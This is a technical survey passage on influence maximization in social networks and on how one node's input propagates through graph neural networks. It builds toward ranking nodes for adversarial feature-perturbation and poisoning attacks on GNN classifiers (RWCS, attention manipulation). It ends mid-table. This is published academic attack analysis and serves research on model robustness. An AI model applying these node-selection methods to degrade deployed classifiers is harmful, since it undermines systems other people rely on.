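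For independent cascades, Kempe and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than $1 - 1/e$ unless P = NP. Both results concern the worst case. *How to Maximize the Spread of Social Influence* (2018) reports that in an early test on a network of 10,748 nodes under the linear threshold model, the greedy algorithm's seeds spread 18% further than the highest-degree nodes and 40% further than the most central ones. Kempe and colleagues measured centrality by closeness, which ignores overlap between seeds.

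### Sampling backwards from the target

The greedy algorithm uses $\sigma$, which is hard to compute exactly, so Kempe and colleagues estimate it by simulating the process many times and averaging. This is slow because choosing 27 documents in Cora requires evaluating nearly 73,000 candidate sets, each with enough simulations for a reliable average. Submodularity saves some of this work. A node's gain never increases as the set grows, so the program can skip any node whose gain in an earlier round was already below the best gain found in the current one.

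Borgs and colleagues found a much faster method, which works backwards. It picks a target node at random, decides which edges are live, and follows the live edges in reverse to collect every node that could have activated the target. The result is a reverse-reachable set. A seed set activates the target exactly when it contains at least one member of this set, so, as *Multi-Round Influence Maximization* (2018) writes it,

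$$\sigma(S) = n \cdot \Pr\big[\,S \text{ contains a member of a random reverse-reachable set}\,\big]$$

The method generates a large collection of these sets, then greedily picks $k$ nodes so that as many sets as possible contain at least one of them. In the twelve-node graph, P and Q each appear in about 50% of the sets, but only 4% contain Q without P. R appears in 21%, none of which contain P. One collection is enough to compare every possible seed set, whereas forward simulation must be rerun for each candidate.

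*Influence Maximization* (2014) found that the first version of reverse sampling was still slow in practice because its analysis called for very many samples. *Reverse Prevention Sampling for Misinformation Mitigation in Social Networks* (2018) describes later versions as orders of magnitude faster than the greedy algorithm with forward simulation. The guarantee becomes $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small sampling error, and holds with high probability instead of certainty. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) makes the running time nearly proportional to the number of nodes plus edges, whatever the number of seeds, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle to choosing a good set on a large graph.

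### When the premises fail

The guarantee compares the greedy set with the best set under the same assumed model. If that model is wrong, the greedy set may not be near-optimal for the actual spread. The table shows the expected spread of three pairs of seeds in the twelve-node graph under four assumptions. In the linear threshold column, each node gives all its neighbours equal weight. In the last column, a node becomes active only when two of its neighbours are active.

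| Seeds | Cascade, probability 0.1 | Cascade, probability 0.5 | Linear threshold | Two active neighbours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3.14 | 6.50 | 8.00 | 8 |
| P and R | 2.98 | 8.47 | 9.75 | 2 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 | 2.55 | 6.41 | 4.56 | 8 |

The first two columns differ only in the transmission probability, but the best pair changes. When transmission is unlikely, little spreads past the first step, so P and Q are the best pair because they have the most edges. Overlap matters more as the probability rises, and P and R become the best pair at about 0.19. An estimate of the probability that is wrong by a factor of two or three can therefore lead to the wrong seeds, and estimates for real social networks are seldom even that accurate.

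The assumption that thresholds are random matters even more. Mossel and Roch's *On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* proves Kempe and colleagues' conjecture that $\sigma$ is submodular whenever thresholds are uniformly random and each node's response to its neighbours has diminishing returns. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) points out that the spread in a single simulated run of the linear threshold model, with its thresholds drawn and fixed, is not submodular in general, although the average over many draws is. If every node has a fixed, known threshold, Kempe and colleagues show that even approximating the best spread to within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard, so no useful guarantee is possible.

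In the last column of the table, P alone activates no other node. Adding Q then gains seven nodes, Q and the six leaves, so the second seed adds more than the first. Every node alone scores 1, so the greedy algorithm has no basis for its first choice, and if it picks R it ends with two active nodes instead of eight. Of the 66 possible pairs, 47 activate no other node. Leaves 1 and 2 do as well as the two hubs, because they activate P and Q, which then activate the other leaves. An attack on a GNN can behave similarly, because a prediction changes only once the total disturbance exceeds a threshold.

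Sociologists use the term complex contagion for behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Seeds then work best close together, where they can reinforce each other. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) used simulations to compare seeding people at random with seeding one person and that person's neighbours. On clustered networks, seeding neighbours did better when a single exposure rarely led to adoption, and random seeding did better when it often did. On random networks, which have few tight groups, random seeding had a slight advantage throughout.

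Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested this idea in 200 villages in Malawi. In each village, government advisers trained two farmers in pit planting, a maize-growing method largely unknown there. The researchers randomly divided the villages into four equal groups. In the first group, the advisers chose the farmers as usual. In the second, the researchers chose the pair that spread the method furthest in simulations where one informed contact is enough, usually one central farmer and one peripheral one. In the third, they assumed that farmers need about two informed contacts, which usually led them to choose two central farmers. In the fourth, they made the same assumption but guessed the network from where people lived.

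After three years, among the 141 villages with data, at least one farmer other than the two seeds had adopted the method in 85% of villages with two central seeds, 73% of villages where the model assumed simple contagion, and 54% of villages where advisers chose the seeds. The difference between 85% and 54% is statistically significant, but the difference between 85% and 73% is not. Overall adoption remained low, at 11% with two central seeds and 7.5% with the advisers' choices, and this difference could be due to chance.

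The best evidence for complex contagion comes from individual farmers. In the first year, farmers who knew both seeds were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers who knew neither, while knowing one seed made almost no difference. In the second year, farmers who knew both were also more likely to adopt it than those who knew neither, but not significantly more likely than those who knew one. The trial gives good reason to prefer central seeds to the advisers' choices but weaker support for the theory of why central seeds work, and Beaman and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are hard to exclude.

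Seeding the most central people can work poorly when thresholds are high. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, simulated networks of 100 people in which a person adopts a behaviour once 15% of their contacts have. When the ten best-connected people were seeded, everyone adopted the behaviour in random networks, but only slightly more than half did in scale-free ones, where people other than the hubs have few ties among themselves. In data from an earlier trial in Honduras, seeding hubs also worked less well for chlorine water treatment in villages where ties were concentrated on a few people. That comparison uses only nine villages, and Hsiao and Christakis infer chlorine's high adoption threshold from its low uptake, which could have other causes.

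### Whether careful seeding pays

Choosing seeds carefully requires a map of the network, which can be expensive. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) ask whether the money would be better spent on extra seeds. For independent cascades on a broad range of random networks, they prove that either a random set with a few more seeds spreads further than the best possible set, or even the best set spreads very little. Simulations on real networks support this. Stanford GSB's *Are Influencers Overrated?*, an article about an earlier draft, gives the example of seven random seeds reaching roughly as many people as five optimal ones.

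A successful cascade usually reaches the hubs without being seeded there. Most people are only a few steps from the well-connected centre of a network, so each extra random seed is another chance to reach it. As Beaman and colleagues point out, this requires that one exposure is enough, that people talk often and that the process has plenty of time. A two-layer GNN does not meet the last condition, since a change spreads only two steps. An attacker may also be unable to add seeds if the node budget reflects the number of accounts they can control.

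In one set of simulations, choosing seeds carefully helped less as transmission became easier. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) reports that Han and colleagues used records of 4,522 devices on a university wireless network to simulate messages passing between devices. They sent out probe messages and chose the 50 devices that the probes visited most as seeds. These seeds reached 51% more devices than random ones when the transmission probability was 0.005, but only 14% more when it was 0.05.

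A cheaper alternative to mapping a network is to ask its members. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, asked people in Indian villages who would be best at spreading news. In 33 villages whose networks the team had already mapped, the people named consistently ranked in the top quarter by diffusion centrality, defined as

$$\mathrm{DC}(i) = \sum_{j} \sum_{t=1}^{T} q^t \,(A^t)_{ij}$$

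The diffusion centrality of node $i$ is the expected number of times that people hear a piece of news from $i$ within $T$ rounds, if everyone who hears it passes it to each neighbour with probability $q$ in every round. With $T = 1$ it ranks nodes by degree, and with unlimited rounds it becomes Katz or eigenvector centrality, depending on $q$. Because it limits the number of rounds, it matches a model with a fixed number of layers more closely than Katz or eigenvector centrality does.

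The team then ran an experiment in 213 other villages. In each, it told three to five households that anyone who called a certain number would win cash or a mobile phone. The team chose these households at random in 71 villages, chose those of respected elders in another 71, and chose those that other villagers had nominated in the remaining 71. On average, the nominees produced 11.7 calls per village, random households 8.1 and elders 6.9. The nominees' advantage over random households is about 44%, but that is fewer than four calls in villages of up to about a thousand people. Network position does not fully explain the advantage. The effect of having a nominee among the seeds declined little when Banerjee and colleagues accounted for the seeds' diffusion centrality, perhaps because villagers also nominate people who are talkative or trusted.

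Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2018), in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*, argue that such trials are less precise than they look. People in the same village influence each other, so the number of villages matters more than the number of people. They note that in a later, larger version of the nomination study, the confidence intervals for comparisons with random seeds span orders of magnitude. The Honduras trial that Hsiao and Christakis reanalysed had 5,773 participants but only 32 villages. It tested one-hop seeding, which picks a person at random and then seeds one of that person's contacts. This tends to find well-connected people, because someone with many contacts has more chances to be picked. In the twelve-node graph, it raises the average degree of a seed from 2.5 to 4.2. The trial reported that one-hop seeding increased the uptake of multivitamins by 7% to 18%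 compared with random seeding, but this result relies on treating people in the same village as independent. It reported no significant effect on the uptake of chlorine.

Chin and colleagues propose using existing data from experiments with random seeds to estimate what the one-hop method would have achieved. In such an experiment, some villages happen to get seeds that the one-hop method would have been likely to pick. They give those villages more weight, in proportion to how much likelier their seeds are under the one-hop method than under random selection. They applied this to two experiments that had used only random seeds.

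The first experiment marketed crop insurance to farmers in China. In the 150 villages that Chin and colleagues analysed, about 45% of households bought it. They estimate that one-hop seeding would have lowered this figure by 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9.1 to a rise of 0.9. The second experiment encouraged students in 28 New Jersey middle schools to take a public stand against bullying. One-hop seeding would have led to an estimated 0.10 more reported conflicts per student, compared with an average of 0.15. The interval is 0.01 to 0.15, but a test better suited to so few schools gives a p-value of 0.085. The insurance estimate is also less precise than 150 villages would suggest, because after weighting they provide only about as much information as 28 equally weighted villages. Both results count against the assumption that better-connected seeds reliably spread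 things further, though neither establishes that one-hop seeding does harm.

Chin and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The friendships that people list in a survey may not be the ones through which they influence each other. Well-connected people may also be harder to persuade, so seeding them achieves less. Neither problem arises in the same form for an attacker who alters the inputs of a GNN, because the model passes messages along exactly the edges in its adjacency matrix and the attacker changes nodes directly, without having to persuade anyone.

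## How far one node's input reaches inside a graph neural network

A GNN processes features by fixed arithmetic, so calculus gives the effect of a small change at one node on the output at any other. Xu and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the JK-Net, define the influence of node $i$ on node $j$ through the derivative of $j$'s final state with respect to $i$'s features. Both are lists of numbers, so this derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian. The influence score adds up the absolute values of its entries:

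$$I(j,i) = \sum_{a,b} \left| \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{j,a}}{\partial h^{(0)}_{i,b}} \right|$$

Dividing $I(j,i)$ by its sum over all senders gives $i$'s share of $j$'s total sensitivity. Computing the exact score requires the trained weights, but Xu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the shares on average depend only on the graph.

### From derivatives to random walks

Take the averaging GCN, in which node $j$ gives weight $1/d_j$ to itself and to each of its neighbours. The chain rule, applied to one layer, gives

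$$\frac{\partial h_j^{(l)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} = \frac{1}{d_j}\, D_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)} \sum_{k \in N(j)} \frac{\partial h_k^{(l-1)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}$$

The diagonal matrix $D_j^{(l)}$ has a 1 for each number that the ReLU lets through and a 0 for each number that it blocks. The derivatives on the right have the same form one layer further down. Substituting for them repeatedly, until only the input features remain, leaves a sum over all walks $v_L, v_{L-1}, \dots, v_0$ that start at $v_L = j$ and end at $v_0 = i$:

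$$\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} = \sum_{\text{walks}}\; \prod_{l=L}^{1} \frac{1}{d_{v_l}}\, D_{v_l}^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}$$

Along each walk, the change can take many routes through the individual numbers in the nodes' states. A route contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is on, and nothing otherwise. Xu and colleagues assume that every route is open with the same probability $\rho$. On average, the matrices $D$ then reduce to a single factor:

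$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right] = \rho\, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} \sum_{\text{walks}} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{d_{v_l}} = \rho\, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\, (M^L)_{ji}$$

Here $M_{ji} = 1/d_j$ if $i$ is in $N(j)$, and 0 otherwise. Entry $(j,i)$ of $M^L$ is the probability that a random walk from $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps, where each step chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours. The walk starts at the node that receives the change and ends at the node where the change was made. The weight matrices are the same for every pair of nodes, so they cancel out of the shares.

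The table gives these probabilities for five pairs in the twelve-node graph. The last column is the limit as the number of layers grows.

| Changed node → affected node | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P → Q | 0 | 0.286 | 0.177 | 0.219 |
| P → leaf 1 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| Leaf 1 → P | 0.143 | 0.068 | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| R → leaf 7 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.406 | 0.400 |
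| Leaf 7 → leaf 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.200 |

An attacker who has only a list of edges can compute $M^L$. Ma and colleagues base their node score, the random walk column sum (RWCS), on this fact.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumption about routes is the least realistic. In a trained network with given features, nothing is random, and whether a ReLU is on depends on the same weights and features that determine the size of the signal. A node whose routes mostly contain ReLUs that are off has less influence than the walk predicts. The result for the average requires only equal probabilities, though independence between routes would help a particular network stay close to that average. The last step of the argument also has a gap, because the average of an absolute value is not the absolute value of the average. Xu and colleagues found that heat maps of influence in trained GCNs looked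 similar to the corresponding random walks, but a visual comparison for a few nodes doesn't show how large the errors are. In a GCN without ReLUs, the result is exact.

The second assumption is that each layer averages over a node's neighbors. The original GCN of Kipf and Welling instead uses the weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, which multiplies the influence of $i$ on $j$ by $\sqrt{d_j/d_i}$. After two layers, P's influence on leaf 1 falls from 0.159 to 0.104, and leaf 1's influence on P rises from 0.068 to 0.104. The difference can be large for a hub, although Xu and colleagues call it small, especially when the two degrees are close. If $d_i$ is 100 times $d_j$, node $i$ has a tenth of the influence that averaging would give it.

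Learned attention causes a deeper problem. Xu and colleagues state that the proof carries over to models such as GAT if the attention weights replace the walker's probabilities, which makes the walk a biased one. This is correct only if the weights stay fixed while the features change. In a GAT they don't, because the model computes them from the features. Before the ReLU, the derivative of $j$'s new state with respect to the state of a neighbour $i$ is

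$$\alpha_{ji} W + \sum_{k \in N(j)} W h_k\, \frac{\partial \alpha_{jk}}{\partial h_i}$$

The biased walk accounts for only the first term. The second arises because a change at $i$ also alters $j$'s attention weight on $i$ and, since the weights sum to 1, its weights on all its other neighbours. An attacker could therefore alter a node's features to increase its neighbours' attention weights on it. Even the first term depends on trained parameters, which an attacker in the strict black-box setting can't see.

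Other architectures change the walk in simpler ways. Residual connections, which add a node's previous state to its new one, correspond roughly to a lazy walk, which is more likely to stay at its current node. A JK-Net that takes the largest value across layers for each entry in a node's representation corresponds to a mixture of walks of different lengths, in proportions that depend on the affected node's features.

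The direction of edges can also matter. *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a GCN in which each node averages only over the nodes it links to. The attacker could add or delete any links except the target's own outgoing ones. Against an ordinary GCN, 96% of the altered links joined other nodes directly to the target. Those links have no effect on the one-way model, where the attacker instead used 66% of the budget one step further from the target, on the outgoing links of nodes that the target links to. This attack reduced the one-way model's accuracy on the targets from 86.5% to 28%.

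A derivative describes small changes, but a network of ReLUs is linear until some ReLU switches on or off, so the derivative's estimate can hold for larger changes too. Ma and colleagues found that the classification loss rose in proportion to the size of the perturbation over a wide range. Predicted labels don't follow this pattern as closely, because they change only when a margin crosses zero.

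### How this differs from diffusion

In the independent cascade model, an active node is fully active however far it is from the seeds, and the process continues until no new nodes activate. In a GNN, every node within range passes on some fraction of the input change rather than becoming active, and the process stops after $L$ layers.

High-degree receivers also behave differently in cascades and GNNs. A hub is easy to activate in a cascade because each of its neighbours has a chance to activate it, but a single neighbour has little effect on a hub in an averaging GNN because the hub gives each neighbour a small weight. The linear threshold model is closer to an averaging GNN because the weights on a receiver also add up to at most 1, but a node that crosses its threshold still passes on its influence at full strength.

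This dilution narrows the gap between P and R. In the cascade with transmission probability 0.5, P activates about 5.0 other nodes on average and R only 1.5. After two averaging layers, P's total influence on other nodes is 1.24 and R's is 1.13. R affects fewer nodes, but its leaves have no other neighbours to dilute the change.

Overlap between sources also works differently than in the cascade, where P and Q were a wasteful pair of seeds because a node can become active only once. In the network, the effects of several changes add up as long as the derivative is a good approximation, so altering P and Q in the same way moves leaf 1 twice as far as altering P alone. Overlap becomes wasteful again when an attacker counts wrong predictions instead of measuring how far outputs move.

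### Bottlenecks and effective resistance

The number of nodes within range can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while each node's state remains a list of fixed length. Alon and Yahav gave the name over-squashing to the resulting loss of information from distant nodes. Black, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, prove an upper limit on influence that needs no assumption about ReLU routes:

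$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\| \;\le\; (2ab)^L \sum_{l=0}^{L} (\hat{A}^l)_{ji}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ limit how steeply the model's update and message functions can respond to their inputs, and $\hat{A}$ is the symmetrically normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops. A node's input therefore has little influence on a distant node if few walks connect the two or if those walks pass through high-degree nodes.

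Black and colleagues then relate this limit to effective resistance. Treat every edge as a resistor of one ohm. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is the voltage between $i$ and $j$ when one unit of current flows from one to the other. It is low when many short paths connect them. For connected graphs that are not bipartite (bipartite graphs split into two groups with edges only between the groups), they prove that

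$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\| \;\le\; (2ab)^L\, \frac{k_{\max}}{2} \left[ \frac{2}{k_{\min}} \left( L + 1 + \frac{\mu^{L+1}}{1-\mu} \right) - R_{ij} \right]$$

where $k_{\max}$ and $k_{\min}$ are the larger and smaller of the two nodes' degrees, and $\mu < 1$ is at least as large as the absolute value of every eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ other than the leading one. The limit falls as the resistance rises. Low resistance permits strong influence but does not guarantee it.

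Resistance is proportional to commute time, the expected number of steps a random walker takes to go from one node to the other and back. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using commute time and finds that adding layers does not remove the obstacle. A deeper target model therefore does not necessarily let an attacker influence distant nodes effectively. The paper also notes that losing distant signals can be useful when a task depends only on nearby nodes.

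Resistance is less useful for ranking nodes. In the twelve-node graph, six separate two-edge paths connect P and Q, so their resistance is $1/(6 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 1/3$. P and its neighbour leaf 1 have a higher resistance, 7/12. The two values match the order of P's influence on Q and leaf 1 after two layers but not after one or three, because resistance combines walks of every length. R and leaf 7 have a resistance of 1, the highest of the three pairs, yet R's influence on leaf 7 is greater than P's on either Q or leaf 1 at every depth in the table.

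Resistance also doesn't account for dilution. Two leaves of a star always have a resistance of 2, but the influence of one on the other after two averaging layers is $1/(2(n+1))$ when the star has $n$ leaves. That is 1/8 for R's three leaves and 1/200 for a star with 99. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) makes this objection with an example in which the resistance between source and destination stays at 2 while over-squashing gets worse. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) adds that resistance only allows comparisons between pairs and gives no threshold at which influence becomes negligible. Researchers use resistance mainly because it is easy to compute. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the Jacobian is generally considered the most faithful measure.

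### The leading-eigenvector argument

A different shortcut ranks nodes by eigenvector centrality. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, give the reasoning behind it. In a GNN without nonlinear functions, features spread according to the power $A^L$ of the adjacency matrix, which breaks down into

$$A^L = \sum_k \lambda_k^L\, v_k v_k^{\top}$$

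where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $A$ and $v_k$ the corresponding eigenvectors. The largest eigenvalue grows fastest as $L$ increases, so its eigenvector, which is the list of eigenvector centralities, should determine how far a perturbation spreads.

This is correct for large $L$, but most GNNs have few layers. The other terms shrink relative to the leading term by a factor of $(|\lambda_k|/\lambda_1)^L$. If the second-largest eigenvalue is 90% of the largest, its term still has 81% of the leading term's weight after two layers and 73% after three, and it takes 29 layers to fall below 5%. Xaviar and Ardakanian describe one of the two detectors they attack as having a single graph attention layer. The leading term also gives every node in a connected network some influence on every other node, even those more than $L$ steps away.

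Normalisation is a further problem, because GCNs multiply by $\hat{A}$ or $M$, not by $A$. Black and colleagues note that the leading eigenvector of the normalised matrix is proportional to the square root of degree. With averaging, the influence of $i$ on any node in its connected piece tends to $d_i$ divided by the sum of $d_j$ over all nodes $j$ in the piece, as in the last column of the table. A deep averaging GCN therefore favours nodes with high degree, not high eigenvector centrality. R has an eigenvector centrality of zero, yet its influence on leaf 7 is 0.375 after two layers and 0.4 in the limit. The argument for eigenvector centrality suits models with many layers that add up messages without dividing by degree.

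How quickly the limit becomes a good approximation depends on the node's neighbourhood. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a Google Plus network. A random walk that starts in the dense core soon covers almost the whole graph, while one that starts in a sparse, tree-like region covers only a small part until it reaches the core after about five steps. An attacker barred from the hubs will often choose among nodes in sparse regions, where the approximation is worst.

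Xaviar and Ardakanian use eigenvector centrality only to shorten a list of candidate nodes that another method picked for their importance to the target. Their test of node selection replaces both steps together, so the attack's success is not separate evidence for eigenvector centrality.

### Removing a node

Influence can also mean how much the other predictions would change if a node disappeared. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, define this as

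$$F(r) = \sum_{i \neq r} \big\| g(G)_i - g(G_{-r})_i \big\|_1$$

where $g(G)_i$ is the list of class probabilities that the trained model predicts for node $i$, and $G_{-r}$ is the graph without node $r$ and its edges. The model is not retrained. Removal takes away the node's message, changes the weights that its neighbours give to their remaining neighbours, and spreads both effects through later layers. If P disappears, leaf 1 averages two vectors instead of three, and Q's weight rises from 1/3 to 1/2. An attacker who only alters P's features causes no such shift in an averaging GCN, so the two kinds of influence can rank nodes differently.

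Measuring $F$ directly means running the model once for every node. Li and colleagues' method, NORA, needs one forward pass and one backward pass for the whole graph:

$$F(r) \approx \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} c_r^{\,L-1-l}\, q_r^{(l)} + \kappa\, T_r$$

$q_r^{(l)}$ is node $r$'s state after layer $l$ multiplied by the gradient of the summed predictions with respect to that state. $T_r$ is a degree-only estimate of how much the neighbours' weights change, $c_r$ is a correction slightly below 1, and $\kappa$ balances the two parts. The derivation treats all nodes as alike in degree, state and gradient, which Li and colleagues call a rough assumption.

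Across six networks and six types of GNN, the estimates had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.99 with the true values. The table shows some of the node-classification results, along with what each part of the formula achieves alone. (DrGAT is a variant of GAT, and TIMME is a model for graphs with several types of edge.)

| Model and network | Both parts | Gradient part | Degree part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 0.903 | 0.876 | 0.869 |
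| GCN, Citeseer | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.829 |
| GCN, Pubmed | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.927 |
| DrGAT, ogbn-arxiv (169,343 papers) | 0.909 | 0.147 | 0.909 |
| TIMME, Twitter (5,435 accounts) | 0.953 | 0.951 | 0.625 |

On the citation networks, the degree part alone does nearly as well as the full formula, which is encouraging for an attacker who sees only the graph. On the Twitter network it does much worse. Li and colleagues also tuned the degree part's settings on the true influence of 10% of the nodes, which such an attacker wouldn't have. The figures are Pearson correlations, which a few nodes with very large influence can dominate, so they don't show that the method ranks low-degree nodes well.

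NORA's approximation matters mainly on large graphs. The direct method takes 41 seconds for a GCN on Cora, but about 41 hours for DrGAT on ogbn-arxiv, where NORA takes less than a minute. However, the true values used for tuning take far longer to produce than NORA takes to run.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the true scores depend on the model. Changing the size of the hidden layers made little difference, with correlations of 0.94 or more. The average correlation between different architectures was 0.88 on Cora, 0.82 on Citeseer and 0.84 on Pubmed. An attacker who measures influence on a surrogate with a different architecture from the target would therefore get a similar but not identical ranking.

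### Influence through training

The measures so far keep the trained model fixed. In a poisoning attack, a node can also have an effect by changing what the model learns. The direct way to measure this is to remove an item from the training data, retrain from scratch and compare the results. *Under the Influence* (2026) shows how influence functions avoid the retraining, by working out what happens when the item counts slightly less and extrapolating to its complete removal. For parameters $\theta$ and $n$ training items, removing item $z$ changes the parameters by approximately

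$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z)$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on that item and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

The formula assumes that removing one item leaves the others unchanged. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) explains that this fails on a graph because removing a node also removes its edges, which changes the states of nearby nodes and therefore their losses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, handle this by treating each affected training node as two edits. The first removes the node with its old state, and the second adds it back with its new state and the same label. They then sum the estimated effects of all these edits.

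Chen and colleagues derived their method for a GCN without ReLUs, whose training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects on the loss was between 0.85 and 0.98. They proved that the error bound shrinks as regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gets stronger, and on Citeseer the estimates got worse when they weakened the penalty.

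They also used the scores from this simple model to choose which training nodes to delete before training an ordinary GCN. On Cora, deleting the top 15% reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 57.9%, compared with 79.0% when they deleted the highest-degree nodes. Smaller deletions worked less consistently. At 5%, the scores did no better than degree on Citeseer and about as well as random choice on Pubmed.

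The estimates are less reliable for deeper networks with ReLUs. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that using an earlier graph influence function to choose edges did not improve the accuracy of such models, and attributed this to inaccurate estimates. It also measured the effect of an edge edit on message passing separately from its effect on the learned parameters, and found that the two were similar in size but only weakly correlated. If the same is true of nodes, a ranking designed for evasion attacks will often pick the wrong nodes for poisoning.

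## Ranking nodes by random-walk influence without access to the model

The walk probabilities $M^L$ are defined for pairs of nodes, but choosing an attack set requires one score per node. Ma and colleagues (2020) derived such a score, the random walk column sum (RWCS), and a corrected version that works much better. The attacker uses the score to select nodes within the 1% budget and the 10% or 30% degree cap, then adds the same vector $\epsilon$ to each selected node's features.

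### From the loss to a column sum

The derivation begins as if the attacker could see the model. Let $H_{jk}$ be node $j$'s logit for class $k$ and $y_j$ its correct class. The attacker wants to increase the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \Big( \max_k H_{jk} - H_{j y_j} \Big)$$

A correctly classified node adds nothing to this sum, because its largest logit is the correct one. A misclassified node adds the gap between the predicted class and the correct class. To first order, adding $\epsilon$ to node $i$'s features changes the loss by

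$$\Delta_i \approx \sum_j a_j^{\top}\, \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\, \epsilon$$

The vector $a_j$ has a 1 for the class that the model wrongly predicts, a −1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If the prediction is correct, $a_j$ is all zeros.

The attacker can't see the predictions on which $a_j$ depends, so Ma and colleagues add an assumption. All nodes' labels follow the same distribution, and the model confuses any given class with any other at the same rate everywhere in the graph. The expected value of $a_j$ is then the same vector $\bar{a}$ for every node. Replacing the derivative with its random-walk average, and treating it as independent of $a_j$, gives

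$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] \approx \rho\, \bar{a}^{\top} W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} \epsilon \sum_j (M^L)_{ji} = C \sum_j (M^L)_{ji}$$

The trained weights and $\epsilon$ affect only the constant $C$, which is the same for every node. As long as $\epsilon$ raises the loss on average, the ranking depends only on the graph:

$$\mathrm{RWCS}(i) = \sum_j (M^L)_{ji}$$

If one random walk starts at every node, the score of node $i$ is the sum of the probabilities that each walk is at $i$ after $L$ steps. In a first-order approximation, the effects of altering several nodes add up, so the best attack set consists of the permitted nodes with the highest scores.

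The assumption about labels implies that a document in the middle of a topic is as likely to be misclassified as one that cites two topics equally. An attacker who sees no predictions has little basis for assuming anything else. A more serious problem is that only nodes the model already misclassifies contribute to the first-order change. On Cora, an unattacked GCN misclassifies about one document in seven. Taken literally, the derivation estimates how much worse those errors become, not how many new errors the attack causes, which is what the attacker cares about.

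### RWCS and PageRank

PageRank has almost the same form. Let $T$ be the transition matrix of a walker who always moves to a random neighbour. As *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows, PageRank is a sum over walks of every length, which for random jumps to any node is

$$x_i = \frac{1-c}{n} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c^t \sum_j (T^t)_{ji}$$

PageRank is therefore a weighted average of column sums over different walk lengths, in which each extra step multiplies the weight by $c$. RWCS uses only one walk length, which is four steps in the experiments. Its walker can also stay in place, which breaks PageRank's tie between P and R in the twelve-node graph.

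| Steps in RWCS | P or Q | R | Leaf 7 | Leaf 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Many | 1.75 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

With one step, the score is the sum of $1/d_j$ over node $i$ and its neighbours, so nodes score higher when their neighbours have few other neighbours. With many steps, the ranking within each connected component approaches a ranking by degree, as it does for influence in a deep averaging GCN. An attacker limited to two nodes picks P and Q with one step or four. With two steps, R ranks first by a small margin, and the attacker picks R and one of the hubs.

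### Why the loss rises and the errors do not

Ma and colleagues tested the score on a GCN trained on Citeseer, gradually increasing $\lambda$, the size of the change to each altered feature. They measured cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. With nodes chosen by RWCS, the loss rose almost in proportion to $\lambda$, and much more than with nodes chosen by degree or betweenness. PageRank gave nearly the same results as RWCS. But the misclassification rate soon stopped rising for both. The same happened when the attacker altered more features instead of altering them more strongly.

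The twelve-node graph shows how this can happen. Suppose a one-layer averaging GCN misclassifies a node once it receives more than 0.3 of the change, when the perturbation has strength 1. RWCS picks P and Q. Leaves 1 to 6 then receive 2/3 each, more than twice what is needed, while P and Q receive only 1/7 each from their own features, so the attack causes six errors. If P and R are perturbed instead, leaves 1 to 6 receive 1/3 each and leaves 7 to 9 receive 1/2 each, which causes nine errors with a smaller total change.

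| Perturbation strength | P and Q, total change | P and Q, errors | P and R, total change | P and R, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
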